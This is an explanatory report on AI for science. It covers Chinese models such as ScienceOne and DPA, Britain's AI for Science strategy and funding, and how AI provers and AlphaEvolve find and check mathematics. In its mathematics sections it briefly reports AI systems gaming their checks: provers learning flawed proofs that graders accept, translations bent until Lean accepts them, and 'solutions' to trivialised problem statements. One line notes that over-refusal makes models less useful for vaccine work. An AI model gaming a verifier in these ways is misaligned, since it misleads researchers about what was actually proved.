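Version 2.0, which the academy launched in July 2026, moves some of the specialised skills into the model itself. Its technical report, *S1-Omni* (2026), argues that a general model with tools leaves most scientific knowledge outside the model. The new version has a shared core of about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). *S1-VL* (2026) shows that this core is a version of Qwen with further training on science and the same architecture.

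The core is connected to several decoders, each of which produces one kind of scientific answer. Suppose a chemist gives the system a spectrum and asks which molecule produced it:

1. The core reads the question and the spectrum together and turns them into an internal summary.
2. It produces a hidden marker for the type of task, here "spectrum to molecule".
3. The marker selects the matching decoder, which builds a molecule from the summary and from details of the original spectrum.

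The answer is *y* = *G*ₛ(*e*, *x*), where *s* is the marker, *G*ₛ is the decoder it selects, *e* is the summary and *x* is the original data. The decoder needs *x* as well as *e* because a summary can lose small details, such as the exact position of a peak in the spectrum. Other decoders give a number for a material's property, mark where on a protein a drug might bind, or produce the coordinates of a protein's shape. A plain language model would have to write out those coordinates as text.

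The team trained version 2.0 on more than 8 million records covering over 200 tasks. Experts helped design chains of reasoning for them, so that the model would learn both the answer and the evidence that supports it. Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026) adds that supercomputers generate some of the training data by simulating molecules.

In the team's own tests, ScienceOne 2.0 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on most of the more than 60 benchmarks. It won 16 of the 18 tests on how the body would absorb, process and excrete a possible drug and whether the drug would be toxic. Newer models have since overtaken both American models, which are also general rather than specialised. ScienceOne matched or beat specialised models on only "several benchmarks", so a chemist who needs to predict a single property may still do better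 with a tool made for it.

Outsiders can check these results because the team has released the model for anyone to download, but only a sample of about 10,000 records from its training data is public.

The evidence that scientists use ScienceOne comes only from official sources. The academy told Xinhua that researchers had applied it in mechanics, astronomy and chemistry. *Novel AI model to advance research and redefine innovation landscape* (Li Menghan, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that the academy released ScienceOne 100, a package with eight models for particular disciplines, in April 2026. It also reports that Liu Beijiang, a physicist at the Beijing Spectrometer, said the system could take over repetitive parts of analyzing the particle detector's 16 years of data.

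Zeng Dajun, of the academy's Institute of Automation, told Li Menghan that the most popular function is an assistant for reading papers. The academy puts its accuracy at 90%, against about 70% for leading foreign systems, and Zeng says it shortens research time by more than 60%. Neither article explains how these figures were measured, how many people use the system or what they have discovered with it. Zeng's claim about the reading assistant's popularity is probably the most believable, since it is modest and fits how scientists elsewhere use AI.

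### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has put more effort into training one very large model. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that the first version learned from over 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data. The laboratory then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and earns a reward for good ones. It combined different rewards for different kinds of task and says that its methods cut the cost of this stage to a tenth.

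Its successor has a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as ScienceOne's core. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory's own assessment, reports that the model can handle more than 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, materials, life sciences and earth sciences, and that it does better on such tasks than private companies' closed models.

The laboratory also runs Intern-Discovery, a platform with more than 200 agents for different disciplines. According to Science & Technology Review, the joint results it has announced include a method that takes 60 milliseconds to arrange 2,024 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, without gaps. This is a good use of AI because the answer is easy to check and speed matters a great deal. The result is also more specific than those in most announcements in this field.

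### DP Technology's models of atoms

DP Technology, a Beijing company, works on the narrower problem of predicting how atoms move. Accurate predictions let researchers test a battery material on a computer before making it. The equations are well known but slow to solve. The usual method, density functional theory, calculates the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of atoms.

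DP Technology's DPA models learn from the results of such calculations and predict the energy of new arrangements of atoms much faster. The force on each atom follows from the energy: *F* = −∂*E*/∂*r*, where *E* is the energy and *r* is the atom's position. This force pushes atoms towards arrangements with lower energy. A simulation calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats this many times.

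Research groups calculate energies with different settings, so their numbers don't match. DPA-2 and its successor deal with this by sharing one large network across all the datasets and training a small separate part for each. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes DPA-3.1, which was trained on 31 datasets of materials and molecules from OpenLAM, an open project that DP Technology started with the AI for Science Institute.

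*ABACUS* (2025) reports that in a test on hydrogen-rich materials, DPA-2 predicted forces with 29% less error than DPA-1, while its error for energy was almost the same. These errors were measured against a quantum calculation, not an experiment, so if the calculation is wrong about a real material, the model will usually be wrong too.

Papers on large atomistic models show more clearly than any plan that government money is reaching researchers. *A Graph Neural Network for the Era of Large Atomistic Models* (2025) lists support from the National Natural Science Foundation, a national project on advanced materials and the National Key R&D Program. *LAMBench* (2025), which compares such models, lists the same R&D Program grant and computing time from the AI for Science Institute. The grant's number suggests that it dates from 2022, which would mean the state was paying for this work before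 it had a national programme for AI in science.

Zhang Linfeng co-founded DP Technology and is also president of the AI for Science Institute. He was one of a few technology leaders who met Xi when Xi toured a Beijing technology district. Goodrich writes that Zhang's team has "reportedly" worked with the battery maker CATL on lithium dendrites, metal needles that grow inside batteries and can ruin them. He calls DP Technology's success in improving sodium battery materials "purported". Claims about the models are easier to check, because DP Technology and its partners have published the code, the data and the trained DPA-3.1 model.

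### What Chinese scientists criticise

Some of the sharpest critics helped to create the field in China. At a congress in Beijing in August 2026, scientists discussed what Xinhua's *From "Tool" to "Partner"* (2026) calls a verification bottleneck. Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that AI produces huge numbers of plausible-looking hypotheses and that scientists cannot verify the great majority of them. As a result, they waste resources on ideas that were never a priority.

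The self-driving laboratories in Beijing's plan are a partial answer, because many of these hypotheses are testable in principle and robots could test more of them. But laboratories still have to choose what to test first, and Li doubts that AI can decide by itself what is scientifically important. He argues that today's systems pursue goals that people give them, and that even one that could revise its own goals could not fully justify its standards or take responsibility for the risks. On this view, China needs good scientific judgement at least as much as it needs robots.

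E told the congress that better research tools will not be enough to get discoveries into industry, and that China must also change how it evaluates and organises research. He wants shared platforms to do the routine work, so that a scientist with a clear question would no longer need a large laboratory (Chen, 2026, *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research*).

How China evaluates scientists matters because AI makes it easy to produce whatever the evaluators count. If they count papers, scientists will use AI to write more of them. Xi wants to end the "Four Onlys", the habit of judging scientists only by their papers, titles, degrees and awards, and the Five-Year Plan says that assessors should judge basic research by its originality and academic value. But Xi admitted that many problems remain after years of reform, and originality is much harder to score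 than a list of publications.

E also thinks that AI specialists are wrongly in charge of many projects. He says the questions should come from scientists who know the subject, and that too few people understand both fields. He warned against adding scientific skills to a general model bit by bit, arguing that hard problems in basic science need a different architecture. He didn't name ScienceOne, but the warning seems to apply to it, because its core keeps Qwen's architecture and adds scientific training and decoders.

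He is probably too pessimistic about general models. In mathematics they have done better than almost anyone expected, and the Chinese company DeepSeek also built its theorem prover from a language model. His argument is stronger for atoms and molecules, where DP Technology's specialised networks build in physics that text alone doesn't supply. His own institute is pursuing that approach with software it says it developed itself, and expects engineering breakthroughs in its automated laboratories between late 2026 and 2027.

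## What is the United Kingdom trying to achieve?

The British government wants the country to stay among the leaders in science as AI changes how research works. It can't match American companies or the Chinese state in money or computing power, so it is concentrating on five fields in which British research is already strong. Public money goes mostly into data, supercomputer time and start-ups, while American companies supply the strongest general models. Google DeepMind is the hardest organisation to assign to one country, because it works from London but belongs to a company in California.

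### The strategy of November 2025

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) sets aside up to £137 million from the £2 billion that ministers plan to invest in AI between 2026 and 2030, or about £34 million a year if spread evenly over four years. Ministers accept that Britain cannot lead the world in everything, and the strategy focuses on five fields, which are engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies.

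The government argues most carefully for its work on data. AlphaFold2 relied on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that began in 1971 and held 172,816 structures by 2020. The government believes materials science and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they have no such archive. It would rather pay for new data than tidy up old data, because researchers can design a new dataset around a particular question. It makes an exception for records that nobody can recreate, such as decades of measurements from British fusion research. It also plans three to five trial schemes for collecting "dark data", mainly the results of failed experiments, which journals rarely publish.

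On computing, the government offers scientists time on two AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which together cost about £300 million. It measures the time in GPU hours, each of which is one hour on one AI chip, and offers three sizes of grant:

- up to 10,000 hours over three months, for researchers who want to try AI in their work
- 200,000 to 1 million hours over six months, for ambitious projects in the five fields
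- up to 1.4 million hours over two weeks, for work on a national mission

The largest grant would keep about 4,200 chips running day and night. Republic of Science puts Isambard-AI's total at about 5,400, so one team would be using most of the machine.

The government aims, over five years, to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers who can apply AI in their own science. It also wants better careers for research software engineers and data specialists, whom universities struggle to recruit and keep.

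The United Kingdom's model for autonomous laboratories is the Materials Innovation Factory, an £81 million centre that the University of Liverpool founded with Unilever. A mobile robot there ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst. People had chosen the ingredients beforehand, so the government's description of this as happening "without human intervention" is true only of the eight days.

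### A medicine ready for trials in 100 days

The first mission is to "develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030". A trial-ready drug is one that doctors can begin testing in people, and getting that far usually takes years. The government wants AI to help with three parts of the work:

1. **Choosing a target.** AI agents would search papers, genetic data and health records for proteins that a drug might usefully act on.
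2. **Finding a molecule that binds to it.** The government has put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium at the Diamond Light Source, a large x-ray facility near Oxford. It is measuring how drug molecules attach to proteins, so that models can learn to predict which ones will.
3. **Checking that the molecule could be a medicine.** Models would predict how the body absorbs and breaks down the molecule and whether it is toxic. A £30 million research hub will develop laboratory tests that reduce the need for animals.

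A new Health Data Research Service, funded with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, is meant to give researchers a single point of access to British health data.

The government has not said when the 100 days begin. The goal is ambitious but imaginable if they begin once scientists have a target, such as a protein on the surface of a new virus. The government points out that an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 was available in 63 days because scientists had already developed the technology for other diseases. But 100 days looks far-fetched if it includes finding a target for a disease like Alzheimer's, where researchers still disagree about what to target. Even if the goal is met, clinical trials would still be needed, and these often take longer than everything before them. The government promises only to "contribute to" getting treatments to patients faster.

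It planned to choose a handful of further missions for launch in 2026.

### What the government has carried out since

The government acted on computing first. The science department opened a call for supercomputer time alongside the strategy, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Government launches AI for Science Strategy*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, is responsible for delivering the £137 million. UKRI also lists £36 million to upgrade Dawn and up to £250 million for cloud computing. AI is UKRI's biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030, at £1.6 billion, according to a government statement that UKPOL reposted, though much of that is for AI in general rather than AI for science.

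Autonomous laboratories have taken longer. Four days after the strategy came out, the UK government's *Sovereign AI open call autonomous labs preliminary market engagement* (2025) invited teams to describe what they were building, but this was to learn about the market and offered no grants. Grants followed in April 2026, when the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* offered £1 million to £9 million for each project. The first round had only £9 million for laboratories and datasets together, enough for one grant of the maximum size. The fund hoped to launch a larger programme later in 2026, which would bring spending to as much as £160 million over four years if the government approved it.

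Universities are also building their own laboratories. The University of Nottingham has developed one that combines robotics and AI to look for advanced materials (Attwood, 2026, *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*).

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, acted faster on AI scientists, which are systems that reason, plan and carry out experiments. Its call for projects drew 245 applications, more than any of its earlier calls. According to ARIA's *AI Scientist*, the agency then raised the funding from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects in January 2026. The projects average £500,000 each, for work that Republic of Science describes as nine-month sprints.

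ARIA gives every team two challenges, one that its system should solve and one that it probably can't. This is a good design because developers rarely choose to show where their systems fail. In one project, University College London is working with the American company Edison Scientific to find out why lysosomes, the parts of a cell that break down waste, stop working properly with age. Another team is building a system to design tests for dangerous microbes.

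### Sovereign AI and Potential Sciences

Sovereign AI launched in April 2026 with £500 million and invests in young British companies much as a venture capital firm does. It can also offer things that private investors can't. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* lists up to 1 million GPU hours per start-up and visa decisions within one working day.

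Science is only part of its job. Its first investment was in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of computer chip work together. Of the six other start-ups that received supercomputer time at the launch, only two work mainly on biology. Prima Mente studies brain diseases, and Twig Bio designs microbes that manufacture ingredients.

Potential Sciences, which Sovereign AI backed on 5 November 2026, fits the science strategy better. Most AI for drug design learns from laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive. Potential Sciences instead uses quantum mechanics to calculate how molecules behave, and trains its AI on the results. China's DP Technology also trains models on quantum calculations. These calculations take a lot of computing power, but Potential Sciences has rewritten the software for AI chips, and its founder, Hatem Helal, says the new code is 100 times more efficient.

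Sovereign AI joined several private investors in an "eight-figure" funding round and is giving the company time on the public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). The computer time may matter as much as the money, because calculation is the company's main expense. If the approach works, it would help most with the second part of the drugs mission, finding a molecule that binds. Quantum mechanics is much less useful for predicting whether that molecule will damage the liver, because that depends on the whole body.

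### The October 2026 package

On 24 October, a few days before the Budget, the government announced another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, increasing the fund's original size by 12%. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. A further £165 million is for protection against biological threats, including £100 million to set up an AI Biosecurity Lab.

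The new laboratory will at first work on detecting outbreaks and other biological threats earlier and on speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The work on vaccines and treatments overlaps with the 100-day mission. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation but will work closely with the health security and defence research agencies.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the companies' contributions. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and technical support. Both also promise "trusted access", which lets approved users work with restricted models or abilities. This matters in biology because the same knowledge can help or harm people, and a model that refuses to discuss how a virus spreads is of little use to someone designing a vaccine. Google DeepMind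 will collaborate on research, and the London company Basecamp Research will share its biological models.

Up to two thirds of the headline £300 million is therefore in credits, which the laboratory can't use to pay a biologist or buy a freezer. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) makes the same point and adds that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said over what period it would spend its £100 million.

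### Google DeepMind, between London and California

DeepMind began in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still runs it from there. Almost 190,000 researchers in Britain have used DeepMind's AlphaFold. But the company's American owner decides how much money and computing power it gets.

Google DeepMind and the UK government announced a partnership in December 2025. Hassabis signed the agreement for the company, but the government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) names the government's partner as Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding, and commits neither side to spend anything.

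British scientists are to get priority access to the company's tools for science, including AI co-scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome (which helps interpret DNA) and WeatherNext (which forecasts the weather). The two sides will also work out which scientific datasets, such as those in fusion energy, Britain should prepare for AI. Priority access helps researchers who would otherwise have to wait, but it isn't exclusive, since Google has also offered AI co-scientist to the American national laboratories.

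The company also said it would open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes robots making and measuring hundreds of materials a day, directed by Gemini, Google's general model. According to the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the laboratory will focus on superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. A superconductor that worked at ordinary temperatures and pressures could make medical scanners cheaper and reduce power losses in electricity grids. DeepMind has predicted many new crystals by computer, and could also use the laboratory to make some of them.

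By early December 2026, there was no public report that the laboratory had opened. It may just be late, since a building full of new robots is easily delayed. In October the company announced a new robotics laboratory in the United States (Europa Press, *Google DeepMind abrirá un nuevo laboratorio de robótica en EE.UU*, 2026). The American laboratory has a different purpose, so it is weak evidence that Google is moving the work abroad.

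Isomorphic Labs is even harder to classify by nationality. Hassabis founded the London company in 2021 to design medicines with the technology behind AlphaFold, and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns it. In May 2026 it raised $2.1 billion from investors including Alphabet, funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore, and Sovereign AI, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). Sovereign AI (2026) called Isomorphic exactly the kind of company it exists to back.

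That is hard to reconcile with the fund's purpose. The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab* refers in its headline to the fund's launch aim of helping companies from their earliest stage through to growth. Isomorphic was already large and was backed by one of the world's richest companies. The stake may still earn the taxpayer a good return, and it gives Britain a reason to be included in the company's discussions. But Isomorphic could have raised the money without Sovereign AI, while a small British start-up might not have been able to.

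### The agreement with the United States

The United Kingdom and the United States signed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. Its most concrete aim for science is to develop datasets in fields that matter to both countries. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, later described Google DeepMind as the perfect example of what the two countries can achieve together, and the company's memorandum commits it to supporting the deal.

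In December the British government credited the deal with helping to bring in more than £24 billion of private investment in November, but that figure covers all kinds of technology. Later in December the United States paused work on the deal because of wider trade disagreements. Shared datasets take years to build, so scientists need an agreement that unrelated disputes won't interrupt.

### Specialise, depend or build?

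Britain could specialise in a few fields, rely on American companies for the rest, or try to build its own equivalent of what those companies have. It is doing some of each.

Kendall made the government's case in April 2026, telling the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that the countries that harness AI will "lead the race to cure diseases, discover new materials" and build stronger armed forces (quoted in TechRound). In June she told London Tech Week that five companies control 70% of the world's computing power for AI (Kendall, in *Liz Kendall’s speech to London Tech Week*). She wants Britain to reduce "over dependencies" without cutting itself off from those companies, and to become "an indispensable partner" so that other countries have a reason to keep it supplied (quoted in Government Technology, *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national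 security*).

The US government seems comfortable with this. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, a note for American exporters, describes the British idea of sovereignty as "about leverage, not control" and says Britain acknowledges having no technology stack without American companies. It then directs exporters to Sovereign AI's grants, which foreign firms can share in if a British organisation leads the bid.

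One criticism is that the sums are too small to give Britain much leverage. A single funding round for Isomorphic raised about eleven times the £137 million for AI in science. Republic of Science praises the pace of British action, but expects limited computing and a small pool of talent to hold the country back, as they did when Britain tried to compete in computer weather forecasting in the 1950s. The newsletter is written by a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy, which is helping to carry out the strategy, so there is reason to treat its praise with some caution and perhaps to give its doubts more weight.

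The other criticism is that free credits create dependence, as they could for American scientists in the Genesis Mission. By the time the credits run out, leaving may be so expensive that the company can set the price. There is also a political risk. When PoliticsHome asked whether American companies could stand apart from their own government in a dispute, one interviewee answered, "It's not clear."

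In response to the first criticism, UKRI says Britain can't win by outspending the largest companies and should look for new ways to build AI that need less data and computing power. It has started two laboratories to do this, each with about £8 million in initial funding. The plan is reasonable but very small, and if it succeeds, the companies with the most computing power could copy the idea.

The government's best defence of accepting credits is that refusing them would leave British scientists with weaker tools. No British company offers a general model as strong as the American ones, and a biosecurity laboratory without the best models would be less able to protect people. The laboratory also reduces its risk by working with several suppliers, and could reduce it further by keeping its data and software compatible with all their models.

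Specialising in data and experiments looks like the strongest part of the British plan, because good measurements stay useful when the models change. But it won't make Britain independent. At Cambridge, Gábor Csányi's team has trained MACE, a leading model of molecules and materials, on Isambard-AI, a British computer with Nvidia chips. Some of the training data came from an open collection of more than 100 million quantum calculations by Meta and an American national laboratory.

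Britain's open data can also help other countries. The government calls datasets "strategic assets", yet Sovereign AI's grants pay a project's full costs only if its creators don't profit from the results and give broad, open access to them. An American company could use such a dataset to train its next model, as Google DeepMind did with the Protein Data Bank. That would be good for science but give Britain less of the leverage Kendall wants.

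## How does AI find and check new mathematics?

AI has moved faster in mathematics than in chemistry or biology, largely because a computer can check much of the work without a laboratory. Most results come from three methods. Language models reason at length in ordinary prose, theorem provers write proofs in the formal language Lean, and evolutionary search improves programs that build mathematical objects. All three make many attempts, so they need an automatic way to tell which ones are good.

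### Language models that reason at length

A language model that has only learned to continue text can write a proof that looks right and isn't. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they already know. One round works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, each with its full reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
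3. The program works out how far each solution's reward is from the group's average.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The calculation in step 3 is *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*, where *R*ᵢ is the reward for solution *i*, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is its standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model this way, and *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) applies the same calculation to proofs in Lean.

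Over many rounds of training, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation or abandoning an approach that isn't working, without anyone having to tell it how to reason.

But bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer, and a theorem usually has no final number to compare with a known answer. Developers therefore train another model to grade whole proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained using such a grader, got an almost perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, a hard American competition for undergraduates. The grader can make mistakes, and a model may learn to write flawed proofs that it wrongly accepts. Most of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems were wrong, even though it had a built-in checker.

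### A short proof in Lean

Lean avoids this problem because a program checks every step by fixed rules. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
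```

The first line defines a whole number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*. This definition uses simpler ones. *Lean (proof assistant)* defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number. Addition needs only two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + succ(*m*) = succ(*n* + *m*), where "succ" means "the next number after".

The next two lines are the statement. They introduce two numbers, *m* and *n*, and two assumptions, that *m* is even and that *n* is even. The conclusion is that *m* + *n* is even.

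Everything after "by" is the proof. The lines that start with "obtain" use the assumption that *m* and *n* are even to get numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*. The last line shows that *m* + *n* is even by using *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*. To prove that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*), it replaces *m* with 2*a* and *n* with 2*b*, then multiplies out the bracket so that the two sides match.

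Lean expands these short commands into a more detailed object called a proof term. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the term against the statement. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes the design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. The design suits AI because the check works even if the proof's author is careless or dishonest. If a model offered *a* instead of *a* + *b* in the last line, it would have to show that *m* + *n* = 2*a*, and Lean would reject the proof.

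### Provers that learn from Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first prover to do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school students. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof's training. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from prose into Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and it trained on every proof that Lean accepted so that it could solve harder problems. Even mistranslated problems were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

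AlphaProof's learning method comes from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the facts proved so far and the current goal to a board position, and each proof step to a move. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it could solve the original.

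ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, divides the work among three models. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes how they cooperate:

1. One model writes a proof in ordinary prose.
2. Another turns the proof into an outline in Lean, made of lemmas that it has not yet proved.
3. A third tries to prove or disprove each lemma, using Lean, a search tool for Lean's mathematical library (Mathlib) and a program for calculations.

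If the third model can't settle a lemma, the system breaks it into smaller ones. If it disproves a lemma, the outline was wrong and the second model revises it. The prover receives a reward of +1 for a proof that Lean accepts and −1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning raised its success on the training problems from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its tool calls fell from about 15 per attempt to 10. According to the first *Seed-Prover* (2025) paper, working with lemmas lets the system combine lemmas from different attempts, so a failed attempt may still contribute something.

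Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of a collection of past Putnam problems, using about ten days of one Nvidia H20 chip's time per problem. AlphaProof had solved 56%, using about 500 days of one Google chip's time per problem. The chips are different, so the two times can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large. Seed-Prover solved only 33% of problems at the level of doctoral exams or beyond. Its developers attribute this partly to Mathlib, which lacks many of the definitions and theorems that advanced work needs.

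DeepSeek had also used reinforcement learning to train a prover, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), to break a theorem into subgoals. The training seems to matter, because *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) had little success simply prompting a model to find subgoals.

Provers have kept improving. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent have solved all 12. According to a timeline from Lean, Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine Erdős problems autonomously.

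### Searching through programs

Many mathematical problems ask for an object, such as the tightest way to pack shapes into a box. A program can score any proposed packing, and AlphaEvolve makes use of this. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. People write a starting program and a function that scores its results.
2. The system picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
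3. A Gemini model suggests changes to the code.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores the result.
5. It saves promising programs in the database and goes back to step 2.

The Gemini model itself doesn't change. The improvement comes from keeping good programs and building on them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of 16 numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for matrices of complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method on the grid and again to multiply the 2×2 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

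Other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications, but they don't work on larger matrices cut into blocks. An earlier DeepMind system found a method that uses 47, though it works only in arithmetic limited to the numbers 0 and 1. The new method has neither restriction, and its saving grows with the size of the matrix. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices means cutting them into 4×4 grids five times over, so the new method needs 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer. A real computer would save less, because it also spends time on additions and on moving data.

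AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searched for it. The starting program gradually adjusted a list of numbers to reduce an error. After AlphaEvolve had changed it 15 times, the program also added random noise, which helps a search get out of dead ends, and penalised numbers far from a whole or half number. Rounding the numbers then gave an exact method that a computer could check.

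Within weeks, other researchers found a version that does not need complex numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025).

Novikov's team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These are good results for a general tool, especially since many of the answers it matched probably can't be improved.

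A search that rewards tiny improvements may end up rewarding a rounding error. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) improves the bound on how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows as they get larger. It dealt with rounding errors by converting its solution to exact fractions and recalculating everything.

A search can also succeed without anyone learning why. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve found the best solution for every perfect square, but some of its programs had just happened to find something that worked. AlphaEvolve can only attempt a problem if someone can write a function to score the answers.

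### What a Lean check leaves open

Formal verification is almost completely reliable in checking a proof's logic, but the statement proved may not be the one people care about. The "absolute reliability of formal verification" described in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), from Tongji University in Shanghai, therefore covers at most the logic. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

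That mistake makes a true theorem impossible to prove, but other mistakes make a hard problem easy. ByteDance's team found that Seed-Prover had "solved" some Erdős problems only because their Lean versions were trivial or simpler than the originals. Lean's conventions can also mislead a translator. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0 because division must always return a number.

Experts can usually judge a short statement by reading it, but some statements are very long. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. Lean code may also omit a paper's main theorem, as it does for about 38 of the roughly 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI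 never claimed that the code stated every main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written one. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in all possible mathematical texts, though an expert can still settle what a particular theorem means. A formal theorem with a valid proof is true even if that proof differs from the written one, but somebody still has to check the written argument before others build on it.

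Extra assumptions are easier to catch. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. *Introduction to Lean* explains that a single command lists every axiom a proof uses, including any "sorry". A tool called Comparator also checks that a submitted proof proves exactly the statement that someone trustworthy wrote. Its documentation from Lean shows a setup that permits only three standard axioms. Neither tool would detect a false assumption written into the statement itself, so people still have to read the statement.

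The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in the kernel, and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it too. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

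Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a more reassuring account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda that contained a different bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. An up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof, so independent checkers are worth running if people keep them current. De Moura's team released a fix for the kernel bug an hour after someone reported it.

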